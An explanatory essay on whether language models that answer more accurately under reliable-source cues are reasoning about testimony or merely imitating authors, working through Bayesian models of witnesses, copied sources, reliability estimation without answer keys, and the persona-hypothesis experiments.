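# Why accuracy that depends on the source does not show that a language model reasons about testimony

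## What are the rival explanations of a model that is accurate when it follows good sources?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it can write the rest by picking one word after another. Signs of who is writing affect those probabilities. If the words "Large studies of COVID vaccines have found them to be" appear under the heading of a medical encyclopedia, a model will probably continue with "safe", but under the heading of a conspiracy forum it may continue with "a cause of cancer". Changing only the heading can therefore change whether the model's continuation is true.

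Real sources do make opposed claims. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) compare a statement by the US Centers for Disease Control that the vaccines are safe with one from the website InfoWars about contaminants that trigger cancer. A heading that names the source can also change a model's answers, even if the heading is only a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of each website in front of its text while they trained a model. They then put the address of either a trivia site or 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, in front of test questions. The choice of address changed how often the model answered correctly.

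A model that is more accurate with good sources may be reasoning about testimony, the philosophers' term for what witnesses tell us. It would then be doing what people do when they hear conflicting witnesses, judge how reliable each one is, and infer what probably happened. But a model that merely reproduces what careful people write would behave the same way, and so would one that has picked up what most people say.

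### What the training signal measures

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, where it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For example, a trained model might predict "Angels", the baseball team, after "Mike Trout plays for the" (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). If the model gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its penalty, or loss, is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as density estimation, meaning that the model should come to match the probability distribution of its training text.

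Suppose 100 documents contain the vaccine sentence, 70 ending in "safe" and 30 in "dangerous". A model that ignores the headings does best by giving "safe" a probability of 0.70, for an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). Suppose also that 50 of the documents have an encyclopedia heading and 48 of them end in "safe", while the other 50 have a forum heading and only 22 end in "safe". A model that uses the headings does best by giving "safe" a probability of 0.96 after the encyclopedia heading and 0.44 after the forum heading, which lowers the average loss to 0.43. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the model to attend to the source.

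That calculation did not depend on whether the vaccines are safe. If they had been dangerous and people had written the same 100 documents, every loss would have been the same, and so would the trained model. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) says that "models compress text, not reality". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the point for general readers by explaining that the statements in pretraining text carry no "true/false" labels.

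Facts influence documents through their writers, some of whom check what they write. In an argument they called speculative, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021, *Truthful AI*) inferred from this that a system that imitates human text will repeat falsehoods that people commonly write, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that making it a better imitator will not fix this.

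After pretraining, companies adjust their models with human ratings and other feedback. Kalai and colleagues note that this reduces some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the pretrained model repeats. The feedback carries information about truth to the extent that the people giving it check the facts. Evans and colleagues observe that checking is slow and that raters find it easier to judge whether a statement is witty or appealing.

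### Source-conditioned accuracy

A model shows *source-conditioned accuracy* when its answers are right more often if the context points to a reliable source than if the context points to an unreliable one. In symbols, over one fixed set of questions:

P(correct | reliable source) > P(correct | unreliable source)

The *reliability* of a source is the probability that its report on a matter is correct. It can vary by subject, so a good medical encyclopedia may be unreliable about football. A fair test of whether a model's accuracy depends on the source changes only the cue to the source, and that cue must not give away the answers. Source-dependent accuracy is defined by the model's outputs, however it produces them, so even a crude program that looked up who tends to say what would have it.

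### Three explanations

In the diagrams below, an arrow from A to B means that the model makes predictions as if B depends on A.

A *source imitator* predicts what a given author, or kind of author, would write, and is accurate only because some authors are.

author → text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia whose contributors disagree. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has a single author, so a model that predicts the articles well has to infer from the opening lines what kind of author wrote them, because that determines what can come next. It never has to determine which propositions are true. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on such authors to hold, as a whole, a belief about any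 proposition, because the beliefs belong to the authors it models in a particular context.

An imitator can model a group of authors as well as an individual. Joshi and colleagues call a cluster of authors who share features such as style and accuracy a *persona*, and they place it above the author, so the diagram becomes persona → author → text. A formal style, or agreement with a few known facts, may be enough to place an unfamiliar writer in an accurate cluster. The imitator can then predict correct statements from a writer who does not appear in its training data.

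A *consensus tracker* represents what sources jointly tend to say about a matter, but not whether it is true.

shared opinion → text

In this explanation, the model represents roughly what the general view is on each question, for example that the vaccines are safe, and uses the same representation for all authors. The heading then determines how closely the text follows that view. An encyclopedia heading keeps the text close to it and a conspiracy forum heading moves the text away, so the model is more accurate under the encyclopedia heading whenever the general view is correct.

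A model that tracks what people believe can easily be mistaken for one that knows what is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises this problem for probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. A probe may instead pick up how common a belief is, or what a person in the text would believe. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on, so a model that tracked only expert opinion would meet their definition perfectly. Surprising truths can reveal that a model is tracking popular opinion. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives the example "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is correct but sounds wrong. A model that tracks astronomers' opinion is much harder to detect, because it would get this right.

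A *testimony model* treats the truth of a claim as a hidden cause of what sources say, and infers whether the claim is true from the sources' reports and reliability.

truth → text ← reliability

On this account, what people write about the vaccines depends on whether the vaccines are safe and on how reliably the writers judge such things. The truth is a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model never observes and has to infer from what people write. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses a simple version, in which a source gives the right answer with probability r and otherwise picks at random among the wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then determines how much a report should change a belief. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose encouraging this kind of inference through *contextualization*, which means rewriting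 training data so that each claim is attributed to a named source.

A testimony model would write falsehoods under the forum heading too, because its task is still to predict text, and an unreliable source often writes that a safe vaccine is dangerous. Changing the heading changes the model's prediction about the text but not its estimate of the truth, so a wrong completion is poor evidence of a wrong estimate. Testing the estimate requires a *factual query*, a question about whether a claim is true rather than what someone would say about it. But it is hard to be sure that the model does not treat the query as one more text by one more author. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty, noting that models can adopt personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, that take very different claims to be true, which complicates what "truth"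 means for a model.

Once the heading is taken into account, the consensus tracker and the testimony model have nearly the same form. Each has a hidden quantity for every question and a property of the source that governs how faithfully the text reflects that quantity. Replacing "shared opinion" with "truth" and "conformity" with "reliability" can leave the predictions about text unchanged. The models differ in what else bears on the hidden quantity. Shared opinion consists of what people think and say, whereas a vaccine's safety depends on biology and affects hospital admissions whatever anyone says. In a testimony model, an *anchor*, a fact known independently of the sources under test, can therefore change the estimate while all the reports stay the same.

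### What follows from the observation

We would expect accuracy to depend on the source under all three explanations, so observing this cannot by itself favour the testimony model. How strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If a testimony model and a source imitator would each show the pattern with probability 0.95, the ratio is 1 and the odds between them are unchanged.

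The observation counts against the simpler explanation that a model tends to produce the most frequent statement whether or not it is true, which Joshi and colleagues call the classic view. Andreas discusses a comparable test in which the context attributes the answers to a "Professor Smith". Models may never learn to tell true answers from false and only sample from the answers in circulation. Or they may learn to tell them apart, and give the true ones when the context indicates an author who means to inform. Better answers under the professor's name would be hard to explain on the sampling view. But they would not show what the ability to tell true answers from false consists of, because a model that separates what professors write from what cranks write will also separate most truths from most falsehoods.

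Language models could still have a testimony model. The loss depends only on text, but that doesn't settle what a model learns to represent as it lowers the loss. Nothing in the loss concerns grammar, yet models learn to represent syntactic structure without explicit supervision, as Andreas points out. If tracking the truth helps to predict what people write, training might produce a model that tracks it. Levinstein and Herrmann defend a general version of this argument. They reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, hold that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth as a means to other goals, and regard the question of belief as largely empirical. They also adapt W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants although the twigs inside run differently in each. Two models that give the same answers under every heading could likewise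 differ internally.

### Where the explanations diverge

On a well-covered topic, a user may never notice which explanation is correct. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It may come from a calibrated instrument, where routine checks would expose an error, or from a text-only model, because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the instrument has a way to respond if the amount of lead were different. A model that only imitates its sources is accurate because their authors had instruments, records and critics to correct them, and it has no other basis for accuracy where those authors are unreliable.

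The table shows how we would expect each kind of model to answer a factual question when the context points to good sources.

| Situation | Source imitator | Consensus tracker | Testimony model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good authors are silent | Guesses what they would have written | Has only the opinion of whoever did write | Can infer an answer from weak sources if it can estimate how weak they are |
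| One good author is mistaken and others are right | Repeats the mistake when the context points to that author | Sides with the prevailing opinion | Can overrule the author if the other reports weigh more |
| Good authors agree on an error | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Repeats the error unless it has other evidence, or reason to discount the agreement |

Joshi and colleagues concede that, on their hypothesis, a model could not generalise to contexts in which its training data contained no truthful statements.

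Every kind of model has difficulty when its sources agree on an error. If all three were trained only on learned European writing from the year 1500, they would probably answer that the Sun orbits the Earth. A testimony model that treated its authors as independent witnesses would be very confident in that answer, because it would count each repetition of Ptolemy as new evidence. To do better, it would have to account for the fact that the authors had learned their astronomy from one another, or have evidence besides testimony against Ptolemy's system, such as the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610.

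## What would a Bayesian model of testimony compute?

If a testimony model infers the truth from what sources say, the rules of probability determine the answer it should reach from any set of reports. Philosophers have worked out the calculation for witnesses, statisticians for doctors, and database researchers for websites that copy from one another. The calculation needs little more than multiplication. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses Bayesian rules to judge how some older language models respond to evidence.

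### One report

Bayes' rule is simplest when we write it in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. When a source reports that the claim is true, the odds change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a source of reliability r, when asked whether a claim is true, says "yes" with probability r if it is true and 1 − r if it is false. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). For a source of reliability 0.6, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. If the claim started with a probability of only 0.1, the same report would raise it to 0.14.

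Many sources say "yes" too readily or too rarely, so the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), describe a source by two numbers: the probability p that it reports a claim if the claim is true, and the probability q that it reports the claim if it is false. The likelihood ratio is p/q. A source that flips a coin has p = q, so its reports do not change the odds. Bovens and Hartmann note that a source known to be a consistent liar, with p = 0 and q = 1, is as useful as a perfect one, because we can believe the opposite of what it says.

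### Several independent reports

Two sources are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one report does not change the probability of the other once we know whether the claim is true. Their reports will still tend to agree, because both respond to the same fact. Bovens and Hartmann explain that such sources observe the facts they report on and take nothing from each other's reports. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply:

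odds after = odds before × ratio for report 1 × ratio for report 2 × …

Suppose that we start with even odds on a question and five independent sources of reliability 0.6 all say "yes". The odds of "yes" become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. If three say "yes" and two say "no", each "no" cancels a "yes" and the probability is 0.6, the same as after a single "yes".

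A testimony model can also favor the minority answer. One source of reliability 0.9 changes the odds by a factor of 9, more than the five weaker sources combined. If it says "no" and they all say "yes", the probability that the claim is true is 0.46. A sixth weak source saying "yes" would raise it to 0.56.

Agreement between independent witnesses is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Suppose that each witness to a crime has an even chance of having recognised the culprit and otherwise names one of the suspects at random. With two equally likely suspects, one accusation gives a 0.75 probability that the accused is guilty, and a second independent accusation of the same person raises this to 0.90. With 100 equally likely suspects, one accusation gives only about 0.51, but two give 0.99, because two witnesses who were guessing would rarely pick the same name out of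 100. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses this pattern as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. When several independent witnesses agree, a report that was initially less plausible can end up more credible than one that was initially more plausible.

### Copied reports

Now suppose that only one of the five sources looked into the matter and the other four copied its answer. Once the original source has said "yes", the copies are certain to say "yes" whether or not the claim is true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.88.

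Copying is often partial. If each of the four copiers repeats the original 80 percent of the time and otherwise judges for itself, it will repeat an original "yes" with probability 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.88 if it is false. Each repetition multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.05, and all four raise its probability only from 0.6 to 0.64. Database researchers apply a similar discount when they merge conflicting data from many websites. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a method by Dong and colleagues in which a source counts as less than a full vote if it probably depends on sources already counted. If there is a 0.9 probability that a site copies from one of those sources, and a 0.8 probability that a copier copies any given value, the site's vote counts as 0.28 instead of 1.

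Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Teachers look for them when they suspect cheating on a multiple-choice quiz, and *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) applies the same idea to data sources. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that a question usually has one true answer and several false ones, so independent sources will often share the truth but seldom share an error. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are each right only 20 percent of the time give the same value, which is almost certainly false, on a question with 50 possible false values. The agreement is about 49 times as probable if one source copies from the other as it is if they are independent. By the same formula, the ratio would be only about 1.09 for two sources that are each right 90 percent of the time and agree on a value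 that is almost certainly true.

This is circular, since we need to know which answers are false to find the copiers, and we need to discount the copiers to find out which answers are false. The database methods start by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. They then estimate in turn which sources copy, which values are true and how accurate each source is, and repeat these steps until the estimates settle.

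### Trust and belief change together

The examples so far took each source's reliability as given, but often we have to judge the source and the claim at the same time. We will probably doubt a stranger who tells us that the Earth is flat, but we may come to believe something unlikely if a trusted friend tells us.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a simple model of this. A source is either a truth-teller, which always reports correctly, or a guesser, which says "yes" with some fixed probability a whatever the facts are. We do not know which it is. Let h be the probability of the claim before the report, and let t be our trust, the probability that the source is a truth-teller. After a "yes",

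P(claim true) = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

P(truth-teller) = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

The denominator in both is the total probability of hearing "yes". The table gives some results for a = 0.5.

| Belief in the claim before | Trust before | Belief after a "yes" | Trust after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A report raises trust in its source when the claim's prior probability (h) is greater than the probability that a guesser would say "yes" (a), and lowers trust when it is smaller. A surprising report therefore lowers trust in its source while raising belief in the claim. Belief rises more when we trusted the source more beforehand.

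When a surprising report lowers trust in its source, agreement from other sources can restore that trust. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.3 and trust in each of several independent sources starts at 0.5. After the first source says "yes", trust in it drops to 0.38. It recovers to 0.53 when a second source agrees and reaches 0.61 when a third does. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) found that people's trust in sources falls and recovers in this way. Participants lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources had all attended the same poor school, as they should under the model.

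People also adjust their judgements of both the claim and its source without being asked to think about probability. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants rated claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, before and after hearing that a nurse or a drug addict had made them. The source affected how much the claim persuaded participants, and in companion experiments an unexpected claim lowered participants' opinion of the source.

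An accurate calculation must track how belief in a claim and trust in its source depend on each other. Suppose both start at 0.5 and the source says "yes". Belief rises to 0.75 and trust stays at 0.5. If the same source is consulted a second time and again says "yes", the correct probability is 0.83, because if the source is a guesser, both reports are guesses. A model that kept only 0.75 and 0.5 would compute 0.90, which is the right answer for two different sources.

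Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested simulated agents that took this shortcut. Each agent started with even odds on a claim and a trust of about two-thirds in a source, then received ten reports about the claim from that source. Some agents used a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which assigns some probability to every level of reliability from always wrong to always right. Neither kind was much more accurate than an agent that never changed its trust. Olsson's model can represent a consistent liar, but even the agents using it failed to recognise one, because an agent that begins by trusting the source cannot distinguish ten false reports that agree from ten true ones. Telling the agents how often such claims are true helped only in some conditions.

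Those agents could judge the source only against their own expectations. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) contrasts this with learning from outcomes, where someone later finds out which reports were right. When outcomes are unavailable, other sources' reports on many questions can partly substitute for them.

### Learning reliability without an answer key

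Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with medical records. Several observers had recorded facts about patients, and Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct entries. *Data coding models*, part of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, lists three sets of unknowns in their model: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and the probability that each observer gives each answer when a given category is the true one.

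The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, often the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to better observers, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. No round makes the observed answers less probable under the model. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure can still stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, especially if the majority was a poor place to start.

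For three independent sources with symmetric errors there is an exact solution that needs no guessing. Two sources agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are p and q, their agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and a little algebra gives

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For a source with reliability p, the quantity 2p − 1 measures how far the source is from guessing. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect source. Suppose that sources A, B and C have reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that we see their answers to many questions but have no answer key.

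| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement rate | 2 × rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

We can observe only the agreement rates, from which we calculate the last column. To find A's reliability, multiply the two entries that involve A and divide by the one that does not. The contributions of B and C cancel:

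(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) uses this formula, written for error rates, to assess people who do small paid tasks online. Two sources would not have been enough, because A and B's agreement rate of 0.74 also fits reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.75.

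The estimates are rough when there are few questions. If B and C happened to agree on 58 questions out of 100 instead of 62, and the other rates stayed the same, the estimate for A would rise from 0.9 to 0.99. Joglekar and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error for each worker.

Parisi and colleagues extend the idea to any number of sources, and to sources that make one kind of error more than the other. Instead of raw agreement, they use covariances, which measure how far two sources' answers vary together. Two sources that always say "yes" agree perfectly but have zero covariance, so the method doesn't count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If the sources are independent given the truth, the covariances between different sources can all be computed from one number per source, and those numbers rank the sources by accuracy. In simulations with 100 sources, 600 questions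 and no answer key, the most accurate source ranked first at least 80 percent of the time and in the top five more than 99 percent. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies an extension of the method to programs that look for unknown particles in collider data.

### The mirror image

The last step for A took the square root of 0.64, which can be 0.8 or −0.8. If 2a − 1 is −0.8, A's reliability is 0.1, and B and C must have reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. These values predict the same agreement rates, because the cases in which both sources are right have swapped with those in which both are wrong. This second solution also reverses the answer to every question. No number of further answers from the same sources can show which solution is correct.

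An assumption about the sources can settle it. Joglekar and colleagues assume that every worker is right more than half the time. Parisi and colleagues assume only that most sources are better than chance, which is enough because the agreement rates already show which sources tend to disagree with the rest. If C's reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.7, for example, it would agree with A on only 34 percent of questions and with B on only 38 percent. Merdes and colleagues argue that we can expect people to be right more often than not, because communication would otherwise hardly be worthwhile.

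An anchor, which is a question whose answer we know independently, can also distinguish the ordinary solution from its mirror image, and it requires us to assume less. If A, B and C all answer one anchor correctly, that result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the ordinary solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the mirror image, so it favours the ordinary solution by 84 to 1.

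### When the assumptions fail

Recovering reliabilities from agreement rates assumes that the sources err independently and that each has the same reliability on every question. Copying breaks the first assumption and can make a less reliable source look perfect. Suppose A has a reliability of 0.9, B has 0.8, and C copies everything from B. A then agrees with each of the others 74 percent of the time, and B and C always agree. The formula gives B and C a reliability of 1 and A, the best source, a reliability of 0.74.

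Reliability also varies with difficulty. Suppose three sources are always right on easy questions and guess on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Every source is right 75 percent of the time, but the formula estimates 85 percent, because their agreement on the easy questions counts as evidence of general skill. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) found that real workers do make more errors on hard tasks when comparing photographs, sorting images and grading coursework. The paper's margins of error still contained the workers' actual error rates about as often as they should have, so moderate departures from the assumptions need not ruin the method.

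With only three sources, violations of independence can go unnoticed, because some choice of three reliabilities can usually match the three pairwise agreement rates. Four sources give six rates but only four unknown reliabilities, so independence becomes partly testable. If no choice of four reliabilities fits all six rates, something besides the truth is making the sources agree.

Parisi and colleagues studied one such cause, a cartel whose members all push the same false answers. If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth, its members' agreement creates a second pattern in the covariances. The method uses only the stronger pattern, so it ranks sources by accuracy if the honest sources produce that pattern, and by how closely they follow the cartel if the cartel does. The calculation estimates whatever hidden quantity best explains the agreement, and identifying that quantity with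 the truth requires an assumption or an anchor. An error that all the sources share is even harder to detect because it causes no disagreement.

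## How can imitating reliable authors make a model accurate?

Bayes' rule can also describe a model that never estimates whether a claim is true. A source imitator applies the rule to infer from the context what kind of author is writing, then reproduces what such authors write on the question.

Suppose a model has learned about two equally common kinds of author, encyclopedia writers and forum posters, and is given a document with no heading. The document opens formally, as 80 percent of encyclopedia articles and 20 percent of forum posts do, so the odds that it is an encyclopedia article rise to 4 to 1. It also contains two familiar statements, each of which 95 percent of encyclopedia writers and 60 percent of forum posters would make. Each statement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so together they raise the odds to about 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91.

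To predict the answer to the next question, the model averages over the kinds of author:

P(answer | context) = sum over kinds of author of P(kind | context) × P(answer | kind)

If 95 percent of encyclopedia writers and 60 percent of forum posters give the true answer, the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.92, up from 0.78 before it read anything. The model used the two familiar statements only as clues to the author. Its prediction did not depend on recognizing that they were true, and a citation style or a spelling habit could have provided the same evidence.

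Inferring the author helps because people are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, which makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Developers usually pretrain models on documents with no record of where each came from. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, models that distinguish sources at all must therefore rely mainly on "superficial stylistic cues".

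### Two models with the same score

Suppose each document has a heading that names its source. On each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, encyclopedia writers give the true answer 95 percent of the time and forum posters 60 percent. A researcher asks an imitator and a testimony model to continue a document under each heading, and each model picks an answer with the probability it assigns to that answer.

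| Heading | What the imitator uses | What the testimony model uses | Probability of the true answer, both models | Expected score, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | These writers give this answer 95% of the time | This answer is true, and these writers are right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 950 |
| Forum | These writers give this answer 60% of the time | This answer is true, and these writers are right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 600 |

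The two models assign the same probabilities on every question, so they have the same source-conditioned accuracy, and we could not tell them apart by asking more questions of this kind.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues proposed that this kind of imitation explains why language models seem to know what is true. In their persona hypothesis, a model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a truthful group, represents this in its activations, and writes accordingly. They also hypothesise that it can do this only if the truthful authors' writing shares recognisable features. No author is right about everything, so the model needs the group to connect a source that is reliable on medicine with one that is reliable on economics.

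They first looked for the persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it processed each question, then had another model judge whether its answer was truthful. They trained probes to predict that judgement from the question's activations alone. The best probes reached about 65 percent on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Probes on the instruction that preceded every question did no better than chance, and scores rose as Alpaca processed more of the question.

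Joshi and colleagues conclude that, while still processing the question, the model infers whether a truthful author should answer. They suggest that the probes detect the question's style or a false assumption in it. For example, "What does your blood type reveal about your personality?" assumes that blood type reveals something about personality. The result would also fit a model that encodes which questions it tends to get wrong. Topic alone does not explain the result, since the probes beat chance within five of the six largest question categories.

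In their second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers to these questions and to a second set, about misconceptions, from a collection called BIG-bench.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
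|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |

Learning that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute the change to the persona, which fine-tuning switches for all topics at once. In support of this, fine-tuning on 20 percent of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on 80 percent, and truthfulness also improved in whole categories of questions that they had left out of training.

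The researchers acknowledge that a model could improve on TruthfulQA simply by learning to deny things, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On the BIG-bench questions, untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered the score, but truthful fine-tuning raised it by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. A testimony model could also produce the main result if fine-tuning taught it to report its estimate of the truth instead of the popular answer.

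### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful authors

To control what the authors wrote, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations. Each equation named its artificial author and applied an invented operator to two numbers. Every operator had two possible rules, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. Truthful authors used the true rule at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20 percent of the time. If the true rule was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful author would usually get 5 from 3 and 2, while an untruthful author would usually get 1.

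The main test had seven authors and four operators. Authors A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers then asked the model to complete equations by D, E, F and G that used the fourth operator.

In one version of the training data, A and B were truthful on every operator and C was untruthful on all of them. The model extended these patterns, favouring the true rule for G, who had been truthful on the first three operators, and the false rule for D, who had been untruthful on them.

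In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the four operators, with little overlap, so there was no truthful persona. Every true rule still appeared in the training data, but the model now favoured the false rule for G, the most truthful author. Joshi and colleagues explain that the training author most similar to G shared two of G's true rules but used the false rule for the fourth operator, and the model did the same when it continued G's equations.

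A model that imitates its sources should fail in this way. The model had seen all the true rules, but no group of authors used them together, so it had no persona from which to predict them together. A separate test with 8 to 20 operators gave a similar result. When the training data contained a truthful persona, probes predicted more accurately whether the model's answer would be true, and their scores varied less.

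But a testimony model would probably have failed too, because the equations contained no anchor and, without a group of generally reliable authors, the pattern of agreement did not favour the true rules. Even in the version with a truthful persona, "true" meant only "the rule that A and B use". Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not have changed the training data or the trained model.

### Storing both answers

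Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the model first identifies the persona and then computes one answer, or computes both answers and then picks one. They trained separate probes to recover the true and false answers from the activations at the equals sign, just before the model answered. They also trained control probes to recover answers based on a different operator.

For the untruthful author D, the probes recovered the true answer 93 percent of the time and the false answer 96 percent. For the truthful author G, the figures were 100 and 79 percent. The control probes recovered only 45 to 48 percent of true answers and 24 to 25 percent of false ones. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and selects one according to the persona. This could explain why a small amount of fine-tuning has a large effect, since it would only have to change which answer the model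 selects.

The finding counts against an imitator that picks an author and computes only that author's answer. It does not show that the model marks one of the two answers as true, because the model could just as well mark them as "what A and B would write" and "what C would write". A model that reasons about testimony also needs both answers if it has to write as unreliable authors. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and Joshi and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the model's choice changed.

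A much larger model also seems to keep a modern answer available while giving an outdated one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that an invisible aether carried light. The role-play instructions changed what the model said but left truth-probe readings largely unchanged, although the researchers caution that such probes may track how likely a statement is to appear.

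Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the persona they describe may rest on superficial features. Their experiments show that some features allow a model to group truthful authors, but not what those features are. They write that this makes it hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truth is, though they take the improvement on new topics as a sign that the features are at least somewhat meaningful. If the main feature were formal prose, for example, a well-written falsehood would mislead the model. They also point out that their artificial authors had name labels and agreed on nearly everything within a group, whereas real authors often lack both the labels and that level of agreement.

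### How an imitator can beat every author

A model can become more accurate than any of the people it learned from just by imitating them, if they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 forum posters answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A model that learns how often they give each answer, and picks answers in the same proportions, will also be right 60 percent of the time. If it always gives the more common answer instead, it will be right whenever the majority is, which is about 98 percent of the time.

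Users can make a model favour its most probable answers by lowering a setting called the temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that some such step is necessary for a model to beat the best of the authors it imitates, if they all cover the same questions equally often. A model that matches their combined answers has an expected score equal to their average. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote.

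Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained a model to predict moves in games between players rated no higher than 1000, and with the temperature close to zero it played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. They found less variety in the moves of this last group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not simply a stronger player who makes random mistakes, so a vote has less to correct. They add that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

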